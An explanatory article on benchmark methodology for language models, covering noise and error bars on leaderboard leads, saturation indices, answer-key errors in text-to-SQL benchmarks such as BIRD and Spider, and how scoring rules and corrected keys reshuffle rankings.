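# Why state-of-the-art gains on language-model reasoning benchmarks often fail to transfer

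## What a benchmark score claims and what transfer means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare systems. For language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment after another, the questions may be sums, exam papers, passages to read or tables to search. A developer runs a model on all the questions and reports the score, which is ranked against other systems' scores on a public leaderboard. The best score so far is called the state of the art (SOTA). Developers who announce a new SOTA usually mean that the model has become better at arithmetic, at reading tables or at reasoning in general, beyond getting more of these particular questions right.

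Benchmark scores have influenced funding and attention for decades. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, opens with two turning points. In 1987, a speech-to-text test run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin, and the deep-learning boom followed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA turned to testing because, after years of grand promises from researchers, its staff needed a way to tell whether a project had made progress.

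In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistics textbooks tell researchers to keep test questions locked away. Machine learning researchers put them on the internet, where anyone could try repeatedly for a better score, and the field still advanced. Hardt adds that technology executives now cite their models' benchmark scores to shareholders.

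### One item, from table to score

An item is one question in a benchmark, together with any table or passage that it needs. The following table comes from Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, who print only the first and last few Summer Olympics; it appears here with the latest Games first:

| Year | City | Country | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
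| 2012 | London | UK | 204 |
| 2008 | Beijing | China | 204 |
| 2004 | Athens | Greece | 201 |
| 1904 | St. Louis | USA | 12 |
| 1900 | Paris | France | 24 |
| 1896 | Athens | Greece | 14 |

One question in Pasupat and Liang's benchmark is "Which years have the most participating countries?" The gold answer, the one the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, is 2008 and 2012. Paid online workers wrote the questions and other workers answered them. Pasupat and Liang kept only the questions on which at least two workers agreed on the answer, about 69% of the total.

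A language model takes in text, so a table has to be written out as a string, a step called serialization. As comma-separated values (CSV), the Beijing row becomes "2008,Beijing,China,204"; in HTML, the same four values sit between tags. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on ten sets of table tasks, including this one. The prompt held the serialized table, the question, and one solved example (five for most of the other sets, whose tables were shorter). Wording, examples and layout together make up the prompt configuration. Software called the harness extracts the answer from the model's reply and compares it with the gold answer.

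Suppose the model answers "2012". What that is worth depends on the metric.

Exact match gives 1 to an answer identical to the gold answer and 0 to anything else, so this answer gets 0. The benchmark score is the average over items, so three matches in four items give 3/4 = 75%.

F1 gives credit for overlap. Precision is the share of the model's answer that is correct, here 1/1, and recall is the share of the gold answer that the model found, here 1/2. F1 combines them as 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. For answers in prose, the units are words instead of years. Even human scores depend on the metric. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) scored the same human answers at 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

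Execution accuracy applies when the model has to write a database query, usually in SQL. The harness runs the model's query and the gold query and gives 1 if both return the same result, so if 700 of 1,000 queries match, the score is 70%. A query for the years in which "Nations" equals 204 would earn full marks on the Olympics table, but it would return the wrong answer if a later Games drew 205.

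Benchmark makers usually divide their items into three parts. Developers fit a system to the training set, choose between versions of it on the development (or validation) set, and measure the final choice on the test set. The test score shows how the system handles new items only if the parts do not overlap. The *WikiTableQuestions Dataset* (2016) documentation lists 14,152 training questions and 4,344 test questions for Pasupat and Liang's benchmark. No table in the test set appears in training, so a system that has learned only the particular training tables has no advantage on the test.

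Six benchmarks recur in what follows.

- WikiTableQuestions is Pasupat and Liang's set, with 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables.
- TabFact, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TabFact*, has some 118,000 statements, each of which a Wikipedia table either supports or refutes. The test set is fairly evenly balanced, so guessing earns about 50%.
- BIRD, by Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, pairs 12,751 questions with SQL queries over 95 databases, and its makers keep the test set hidden.
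- SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, and every answer is a stretch of text from the passage.
- GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, holds about 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems in school arithmetic; each takes two to eight steps, and only the final answer counts.
- MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options each, so that chance is 25%.

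### Seven premises behind "A is better"

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are philosophers of science, argue that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, which they write as M ∧ A → I. The measurement is a system's average score on the test set. Even the most modest inference is about the average the system would reach over endlessly many new items from the same source. For this inference, they require that the test items be independent of the system, that they be a random sample from a single source, and that there be enough of them. Any claim about a wider task needs more assumptions. Inferring that a system is better at the task because it leads the leaderboard requires seven in total.

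1. *The difference exceeds noise.* Another sample of questions would have produced another score. For a system that gets 80% right on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead on a test the size of GSM8K's may be luck. Small leads become the rule at saturation, when the best systems crowd together near the ceiling. On the first version of SQuAD the top F1 score passed the human one in September 2018, about two years after launch, and had reached 95.38 by 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

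2. *The answer key is right.* When Rajpurkar and colleagues went through 192 SQuAD items by hand, they disagreed with the recorded answer, or found that the question had no single answer, in 6.1% of them. A lead of two points could lie entirely within items like these.

3. *Nobody selected the system on these items.* A team that tries fifty versions and publishes the one with the highest test score has picked partly for skill and partly for good fortune on that one test. The part due to fortune is adaptive overfitting, and it vanishes on new questions.

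4. *The system did not train on the items.* Models learn from huge scrapes of the web, where many test sets sit in the open, and contamination by test questions turns an exercise in reasoning into one of recall.

5. *The result does not hang on an arbitrary prompt.* Ashury-Tahan and colleagues put every item to every model in 35 ways, combining seven serializations with changes such as shuffled rows. The information stayed the same. The scores on a single item varied widely, even for the strongest models.

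6. *The comparison is complete and like for like.* Li and colleagues ran models on BIRD with and without short notes on what the database entries mean (for instance, that a basketball "center" appears as "pos = C"). On the test set Claude 2 scored 49.02% with the notes and GPT-4 scored 34.88% without them. Someone who set those two numbers side by side would pick the wrong winner, since GPT-4 with the notes reached 54.89%.

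7. *The items stand for the wider task.* Chen and colleagues dropped complicated tables from TabFact and kept those with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns. The databases in BIRD average 549,000 rows. Both benchmarks test the use of tabular data, and success on one is thin evidence about the other.

The last premise has drawn the most fundamental criticism. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that every benchmark is finite and tied to a context, so none can measure progress towards something as vague as "language understanding". They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling them "general". A developer can meet that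 objection by naming a narrower task.

The premises hold to varying degrees. A weak premise removes a reason to believe that A is better than B, but it does not prove that A is no better. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. The claim "A answered more of these 4,344 questions correctly with this prompt" needs hardly any assumptions, but few people would choose a model on that basis.

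### Four degrees of transfer

A gain transfers if it persists on items or tasks other than the ones the developer reported it on. How much of the gain we can expect to persist depends on how much the new test differs from the original.

The nearest case is new items of the same kind, such as more Wikipedia tables with questions from similar workers under the same instructions. A gain that disappears here was only a gain on the original list of questions. The next case is the same items in altered form. The Olympics table can list its rows in a different order, or a word problem can swap its names and numbers, and someone who understood the original would hardly notice. Harder or structurally different tests are further from the original benchmark. Li and colleagues built BIRD because Spider, an earlier benchmark for database queries, had small and tidy databases. The top score on Spider had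 risen from 53.5% to 85.3% in three years. DIN-SQL, the prompting method behind that record, scored 55.90% on BIRD when Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-4, compared with 92.96% for people.

Real work is the furthest step, and accuracy may no longer be the right measure there. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of weather forecasting. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several of the main measures in the benchmark WeatherBench. At longer range, though, it tends to produce blurred forecasts that hedge against error, and the standard metrics penalise a missed storm too lightly. An energy company or a flood agency needs to know how much damage a wrong forecast would do, which a leaderboard doesn't measure. The same problem arises when an analyst gives a language model a company's accounts. A plausible but wrong total may do far more harm than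 a reply that the data are missing, but exact-match scoring gives both 0.

### Transfer of the score and transfer of the ranking

DIN-SQL scored almost 30 points lower on BIRD than on Spider but kept first place among the systems that Li and colleagues tried. It beat plain GPT-4 by only one point, so the order at the very top is weak evidence that rankings carry over. The score and the ranking can each transfer, and often one does without the other. The score transfers if a system that gets 90% on the old test gets about 90% on the new one, and the ranking transfers if the system that led on the old test still leads.

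Suppose model A scores 90% on a benchmark and model B scores 85%. If they score 78% and 73% on a new test, the ranking and the five-point gain have transferred, but the scores have not. If they score 78% and 77%, the ranking still holds, but most of the gain has disappeared. A buyer needs only the ranking to choose between the models. They need the score to know how often the chosen model will be wrong, and the size of the gain matters most for deciding whether A is worth a higher price.

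In image classification, model rankings have held up well across datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14% lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt and a co-author later built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size, trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking again. Hardt concludes that benchmarks give reliable rankings but not reliable accuracy figures.

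Hardt doubts that this reassurance extends to language models. ImageNet models all trained on the same images, but language models train on different and mostly undisclosed mixtures of text. One model may have trained on far more examples of a certain kind of question than another, which can let it outscore a better model. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

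*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers evidence for this diagnosis. When the researchers tested models without additional training, the models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematical word problems. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had gone through the same round of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which needed no separate training data. Unequal familiarity with the type of question can explain this change. Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of MathQA's data contain inconsistencies, but those flaws were present both before and after the training, so they cannot explain why the rankings became more similar.

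Adding a few weak models to a broad leaderboard that averages many tasks can also reorder the models at the top, as Hardt points out. The order may barely hold when the new test is a different task altogether. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on tests of common sense with how they ranked on the downstream tasks that such tests should help to predict. A model typically moved six or seven places, and the top three on one list shared few names with the top three on the other, so someone who picked a model by its common-sense score would often have picked the wrong one. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which should have made them easy to rank. However, they included Pythia and OPT models from 2022 and 2023, which are well behind today's best, so the changes in rank may differ in size on current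 leaderboards.

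## Saturation and the loss of separation between leading models

A lead is hardest to distinguish from noise when a benchmark is saturated, because chance could then account for the entire ranking of the leading models. How large a lead must be to exceed noise depends mostly on the number of items and on whether the two models fail on the same ones.

### The error bar on a lead

If a model gets a share s of the items right, its result on a single item, 1 or 0, has a variance of s(1 − s). Averaging over n independent items divides that variance by n, and the square root is the standard error of the score:

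SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For the gap Δ between two models, the two variances add up:

SE(Δ) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n )

If model A scores 92% and model B scores 89% on a benchmark of 2,500 items, the per-item variances are 0.0736 and 0.0979. Dividing their sum by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0083, or 0.83 points, for the difference between the scores. Statisticians usually treat a gap as real once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much only about one time in twenty. The three-point lead is well above that threshold, at 3.6 standard errors. A lead of 95% to 94% on 1,000 items would fall below it, because the standard error would be 1.02 points.

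The two models answer the same items, and strong models tend to fail the same hard ones, but the formula for the gap treats their questions as separate random samples. A paired comparison makes use of this overlap by looking only at the items that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose that, in the 95-to-94 case, A alone solved 12 items and B alone solved 2. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. Now suppose that A alone solved 35 items and B alone solved 25. A still leads by ten items and the scores are unchanged, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, requires item-by-item results, so readers can't distinguish the two cases from a leaderboard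 that reports only averages.

### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

Researchers have used "saturated" loosely, sometimes for benchmarks on which models have matched human performance and sometimes for those on which scores have stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. That maximum may be below 100%, for instance because some of the reference answers are wrong.

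A benchmark has stagnated when the top models score about the same but well below the maximum. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too coarse to show the differences between them. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-1 has since become saturated, with five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% in the results table of OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

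Saturation is distinct from matching human performance, because a benchmark can keep separating models after the best of them has passed the human score. Scores on SQuAD, for example, kept rising after that point. Human scores are also often missing or measured differently across studies.

Saturation can be a sign that models have mastered a task, but it does not prove it. If a benchmark is sound and covers a clearly defined skill, models that score near the maximum may simply have that skill, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a good outcome. But scores can also cluster near the maximum because the items are too easy or too few, and the models may then still differ in ways the benchmark cannot measure. Akhtar and Reuel think saturation is most harmful on benchmarks with known flaws, because it gives policymakers false confidence that they have settled a question about what AI can do.

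### An index of crowding at the top

To compare many benchmarks at once, Akhtar and colleagues turn the closeness of the top models into a number between 0 and 1. They take the five best scores on a leaderboard and divide the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(Δ)

S = exp(−R²)

If the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of 1.96 standard errors gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues label an S of 0.7 or more "high" saturation, 0.9 or more "very high" and anything below 0.01 "very low". They use five models because most leaderboards in their sample list five to seven recent, capable ones. Fewer would make the index unstable, and more would include outdated models.

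They calculate standard errors using an effective sample size, by default the square root of n, instead of the textbook's n, the number of items. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would make the standard errors of the largest benchmarks so small that those benchmarks would almost never count as saturated.

This choice can change whether two scores count as hard to tell apart or clearly different. Suppose 92% and 89% are the first and fifth scores on the benchmark of 2,500 items. With the effective sample size of 50, the standard error is 5.9 points instead of 0.83, R is 0.03/0.0586 = 0.51, and S is 0.77, which counts as "high" saturation. With all 2,500 items, R is 3.6 and S is about 0.000002.

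Akhtar and colleagues calculate R for five real benchmarks using the reduced sample. The last column of the table adds R for the full number of items, which is larger than R for the reduced sample by a factor of the fourth root of n.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | S | R, reduced sample | R, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly renewed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
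| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

On the reduced sample, none of the five benchmarks reaches 1.96, including Humanity's Last Exam, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as still separating models strongly. With all items counted, Humanity's Last Exam clearly does separate them, and only LiveBench and Math-500 fall short. The index is therefore best used to rank benchmarks by how crowded they are, and is a poor test of whether a particular lead is real.

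Even with all the items, a threshold of 1.96 is a little too lenient for a gap between first and fifth place, because picking the best and worst of five scores partly selects for luck. Five equally good models with independent errors would show an R of about 1.6 on average, and the 5% threshold for such a group is about 2.7. The lead in the worked example exceeds that threshold, and LiveCodeBench's barely exceeds it.

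The index also leaves out half of the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. The leading model is therefore always "at the ceiling", however low its score. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

Akhtar and colleagues also checked how far the results depend on their settings. When they used the number of items instead of its square root, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band, out of five from "very low" to "very high". Ignoring test size altogether gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23.3% in the same band. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, with 48.3% in the same band. They note that most of the moves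 were to a neighbouring band and conclude that the ordering is stable. The band a benchmark falls into is much less stable than its place in the order.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues chose their benchmarks by going through 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks they found, they kept text-only ones that appeared in at least five of these documents and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They then added some from the research literature to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of the final 60, such as age, size, language and how their makers wrote the questions.

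Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The count depends on the reduced sample. Using every item would raise R and lower S for every benchmark, so fewer than 29 would probably qualify. A safer conclusion is that the top five scores are close together on about half of the benchmarks that developers often cite.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average S rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Akhtar and colleagues report that this unadjusted trend is not statistically significant, but the comparison has little data, with only 60 benchmarks split among three age groups. In a regression that accounted for many properties at once, age and test size were the two most consistent factors. The researchers suggest that years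 of tuning models against a fixed target bring scores closer together, but say their data cannot establish the cause.

Age also explains some apparent advantages of other designs. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49. Heavily cited benchmarks appeared more saturated, but that link was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age. Hiding the test set made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks hid theirs. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

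Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests partly for this reason. The advice is sound, since more items shrink the error bar. But S is calculated partly from the number of items. If two benchmarks have identical scores and one has 16 times as many items, its R is twice as large and its S is lower. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the formula and does not show that scores on large benchmarks lie further apart.

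### FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when GSM8K and similar tests no longer separated the leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, which saturated in fourteen months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check.

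When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Across all their attempts, models had solved three problems in total, and Epoch wrote on its website that some of the others might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

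In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the test's problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of these are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. Results from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable, but errors in the first version cannot account for a rise of more than 90 points.

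Epoch's verdict concerns the ceiling, and the models below Astra were still well spread out. OpenAI's table gives 87.8% to both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, 83.0% to GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% to Claude Opus 5. Applied to these four scores and Astra's, the formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives an S of about 0.18, or "low" saturation. The same table shows much less separation on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The best model in the original 2023 GPQA paper scored 38.8%.

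Still, 41 problems is a very small sample. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so the scores that 量子位 and OpenAI give Claude Fable 5, 90.2% and 87.8%, differ by only one problem. Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did and four more, the lead could be luck, because when two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them gets all four one time in eight. Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by ten problems, which luck is unlikely to explain.

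Two of Epoch AI's earlier experiments on Tier 4 show the noise. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but only four were the same. The standard error in the formulas above reflects the choice of items, and variation between attempts adds further uncertainty to the comparison. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI can access and 55% of the 20 that Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch does not consider even this 30-point difference statistically significant.

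A nearly perfect score also gives little information about how a model reached its answers, because Tier 4 checks only the final result. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* discusses two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote several of the problems in the tier. According to Pantone, models solved both validly, but with numerical shortcuts that Pantone had not intended. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and said that the model's approach to it was close to the intended one.

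Epoch has since moved on to problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other systems solved none. Those four are tied at 0%, so a test this hard can't rank them either.

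### What correct answers still reveal

Exact-match scoring gives each item a 1 or a 0. The full transcript of a model's work on an item includes its reasoning, its calls to tools such as a code interpreter, and its messages to the user. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether transcripts can still distinguish models once they all get the answer right.

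The researchers recreated saturation from past data. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all solved it. The researchers measured each new model's true ability on the remaining, harder items with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates model ability and item difficulty together. The prediction methods used only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items, so they could not rely on the number of right answers.

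The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline estimate for each model was the average ability of the earlier group, which is the best guess available to someone who knows only that the model solved every easy item. The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability. It cut the average squared error by a factor of 5.3, to 0.26. Scoring each transcript on its own gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length and writing style gave 0.86. Neither was significantly better than the baseline, so the pairwise judge was probably responding to more than the greater length of stronger models' transcripts.

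Models with equal scores on the easy items thus differed in ability, which is direct evidence that a tie on a saturated benchmark does not make two models equal. It is less certain that transcripts can replace a harder test. When the researchers repeated the exercise on earlier periods, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods for mathematics and science. Judging calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. Old scores are also least useful as a guide when a new kind of model appears.

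Another obstacle is that companies selling closed models often do not release the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, so the researchers relied mainly on open-weight reasoning models.

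## Wrong answer keys and scoring rules

A model's lead on a benchmark can be too large to be due to chance and still come from errors in the answer key. Adding items shrinks the standard error, but it does not lower the share of wrong answers in the key. If annotators get one answer in ten wrong, about a tenth of the key will be wrong however many items the test has.

### False ceilings

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's gold answers is wrong. A system that answers every question correctly then scores only 1 − e, because its correct answers to the faulty items do not match the key. With 10% of the key wrong, this false ceiling is 90%, and the missing ten points look like room for improvement. For an imperfect system,

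score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where a is the system's accuracy on the sound items and m is the share of faulty items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the annotators.

Once a is close to 100%, the score can rise further only through m. This can happen without cheating, because models and people naturally make some of the same mistakes, and a model trained on questions by the same annotators can pick up their habits. In the example below, 100 of 1,000 items have a wrong gold answer.

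| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 900 sound items | 882 | 855 |
| Correct answers on the 100 faulty items | 98 | 50 |
| Matches with the wrong gold answer | 2 | 40 |
| Score with the original key | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Score with a corrected key | 98.0% | 90.5% |

B ranks first by 1.1 points, although A is 7.5 points better. B matches 38 more of the key's wrong answers than A does, which outweighs A's lead of 27 on the correctly keyed items. Here, each extra point of agreement with the annotators' mistakes offsets a ninth of a point of accuracy on the correctly keyed items. If half the key were wrong, it would offset a full point.

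### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

An answer-key error rate of one half is realistic for database queries. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider that runs on the Snowflake cloud database, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. For BIRD they used Mini-Dev, an official sample of the development set with 498 distinct items. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 items, but the audit covers only the 121 that had published gold queries. An item counted as wrong if it had at least one of four kinds of error.

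| Kind of error | Example | Share of faulty BIRD items | Share of faulty Spider items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order | 29% | 49% |
| The query does not fit the data | No filter to separate schools from school districts | 58% | 58% |
| The annotators got the subject matter wrong | "K-12" taken to mean grades 1 to 12 | 11% | 12% |
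| The question is ambiguous | A "doctor's diagnosis" that two tables record | 30% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some items have several errors.

One Spider question asks about the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for defining a point expects the longitude first, but the annotators put the latitude first in the gold query, which moves the search to northern Ukraine. A system that uses the correct order therefore looks up the weather in a different place from the gold query.

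The "K-12" question in BIRD asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The note supplied with the question equates these grades with K-12, and the gold query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which also includes kindergarten. Because the note and the gold query share this mistake, a system earns the point by following the note and may lose it by correctly excluding kindergarten.

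First, an AI agent that the researchers had built on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries against each item's database and reported possible errors. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every flagged item, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 flagged BIRD items and 70 of the 79 flagged Spider items. Finally, they looked for the same error patterns in items the agent had passed, and added the BIRD errors that a team at Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

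Of the 498 BIRD items, 263 were wrong (52.8%), as were 76 of the 121 Spider items (62.8%). Arcwise had found errors in 32.3% of the BIRD items. Both benchmarks had been checked before release. BIRD's makers used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, and Spider's makers had corrected 45% of their items in one round of checks and 5% in another.

Even with these error rates, a perfect system could score above 47% on BIRD and 37% on Spider, because it may read an ambiguous question as the annotators did, and a faulty gold query can still return the right result from the data at hand. In a separate sample of 100 BIRD items, the researchers found errors in 48, but one system still scored 71% with the original key, so it must have earned credit on at least 19 of the faulty items.

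### Sixteen agents and a corrected key

Jin and colleagues drew that sample at random from the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set and used it to test the leaderboard. They corrected all 48 faulty items, rewriting the gold query in 41, the question in 19 and the accompanying notes in 17. In six cases they also added data, because a wrong query would otherwise have passed. For example, one question asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorted the lap times as text, which made "11:00" count as less than "2:00". No lap in the database was long enough to expose the mistake, so the researchers added a fictional driver who took just over 11 minutes.

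They then ran 16 agents on the items in their original and corrected forms. An agent, in this setting, is a system that prompts a language model in several steps, for instance to find the relevant columns, write a query and revise it. The 16 were all the open-source agents on the BIRD leaderboard whose results the researchers could reproduce. The agents that moved furthest or reached first place were these:

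| Agent | Rank with the original items | Rank with the corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. Relative changes ranged from −7% for one agent (56% to 52%) to +31% for CHESS (62% to 81%). Agents moved five places in the ranking on average. GSR dropped nine places even though its score improved slightly, because most of the others improved much more.

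Some of the reshuffling came from agents that had made the same mistakes as the annotators. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues on five of the agents, describes four items on which the annotators had left out the SQL keyword DISTINCT. Without it, a query that counts customers from a list of orders counts someone with three orders three times. OpenSearch-SQL also left it out and got credit for all four items, while CHESS got no credit for any of them until the researchers fixed the key. These four items account for eight points of the 21-point swing between the two agents, from a nine-point lead for OpenSearch-SQL to a twelve-point lead for CHESS.

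The ranking on the 100 original items had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample reproduced the leaderboard fairly well. The ranking on the original items had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected items.

This is good evidence that errors in the answer key can overturn a leaderboard, but the corrected ranking is not a reliable guide to which agent is best. It rests on only 100 items, and with 16 agents, a rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.32 runs from −0.2 to 0.7. The agents' output also seems to vary between runs. CHESS gained 26 items from the corrections and lost four, but its score rose by 19 points instead of 22, so it must have lost three on items that nobody had corrected.

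The ranking also depends on how people correct the answer key. When they fixed only the SQL and not the faulty questions and notes, the ranking correlated at just 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items. An agent that follows a misleading note gets opposite grades under the two corrections.

The Spider figure has even narrower support, because it covers less than a quarter of the benchmark and the researchers did not rerun any agents on it. They used the gold queries as they stood on August 20, 2025, before Spider's makers updated them on October 29. The earlier paper had put the error rate at 66.1%, using an older version of the questions. Neither rate necessarily describes the current benchmark.

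### When the scoring rule is at fault

A harness that compares answers badly can produce wrong scores even when the answer key is correct. *GLEAN* (Wang, 2026) measured this with Squall, a dataset that adds gold SQL queries to 11,276 questions from WikiTableQuestions. Each query should return the stored answer to its question. Wang ran all the queries and compared the results of the 10,739 that worked with the stored answers.

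Under strict string matching, only 37.9% of the query results agreed with the stored answers. Agreement rose to 89.8% for the same queries and answers under a tolerant rule that ignored capitals and punctuation, accepted an answer contained within another, and allowed small numerical differences. A system that wrote all of these queries perfectly would score 38% or 90% depending on the rule, and most of its failures under the strict rule would be unrelated to its ability to read a table.

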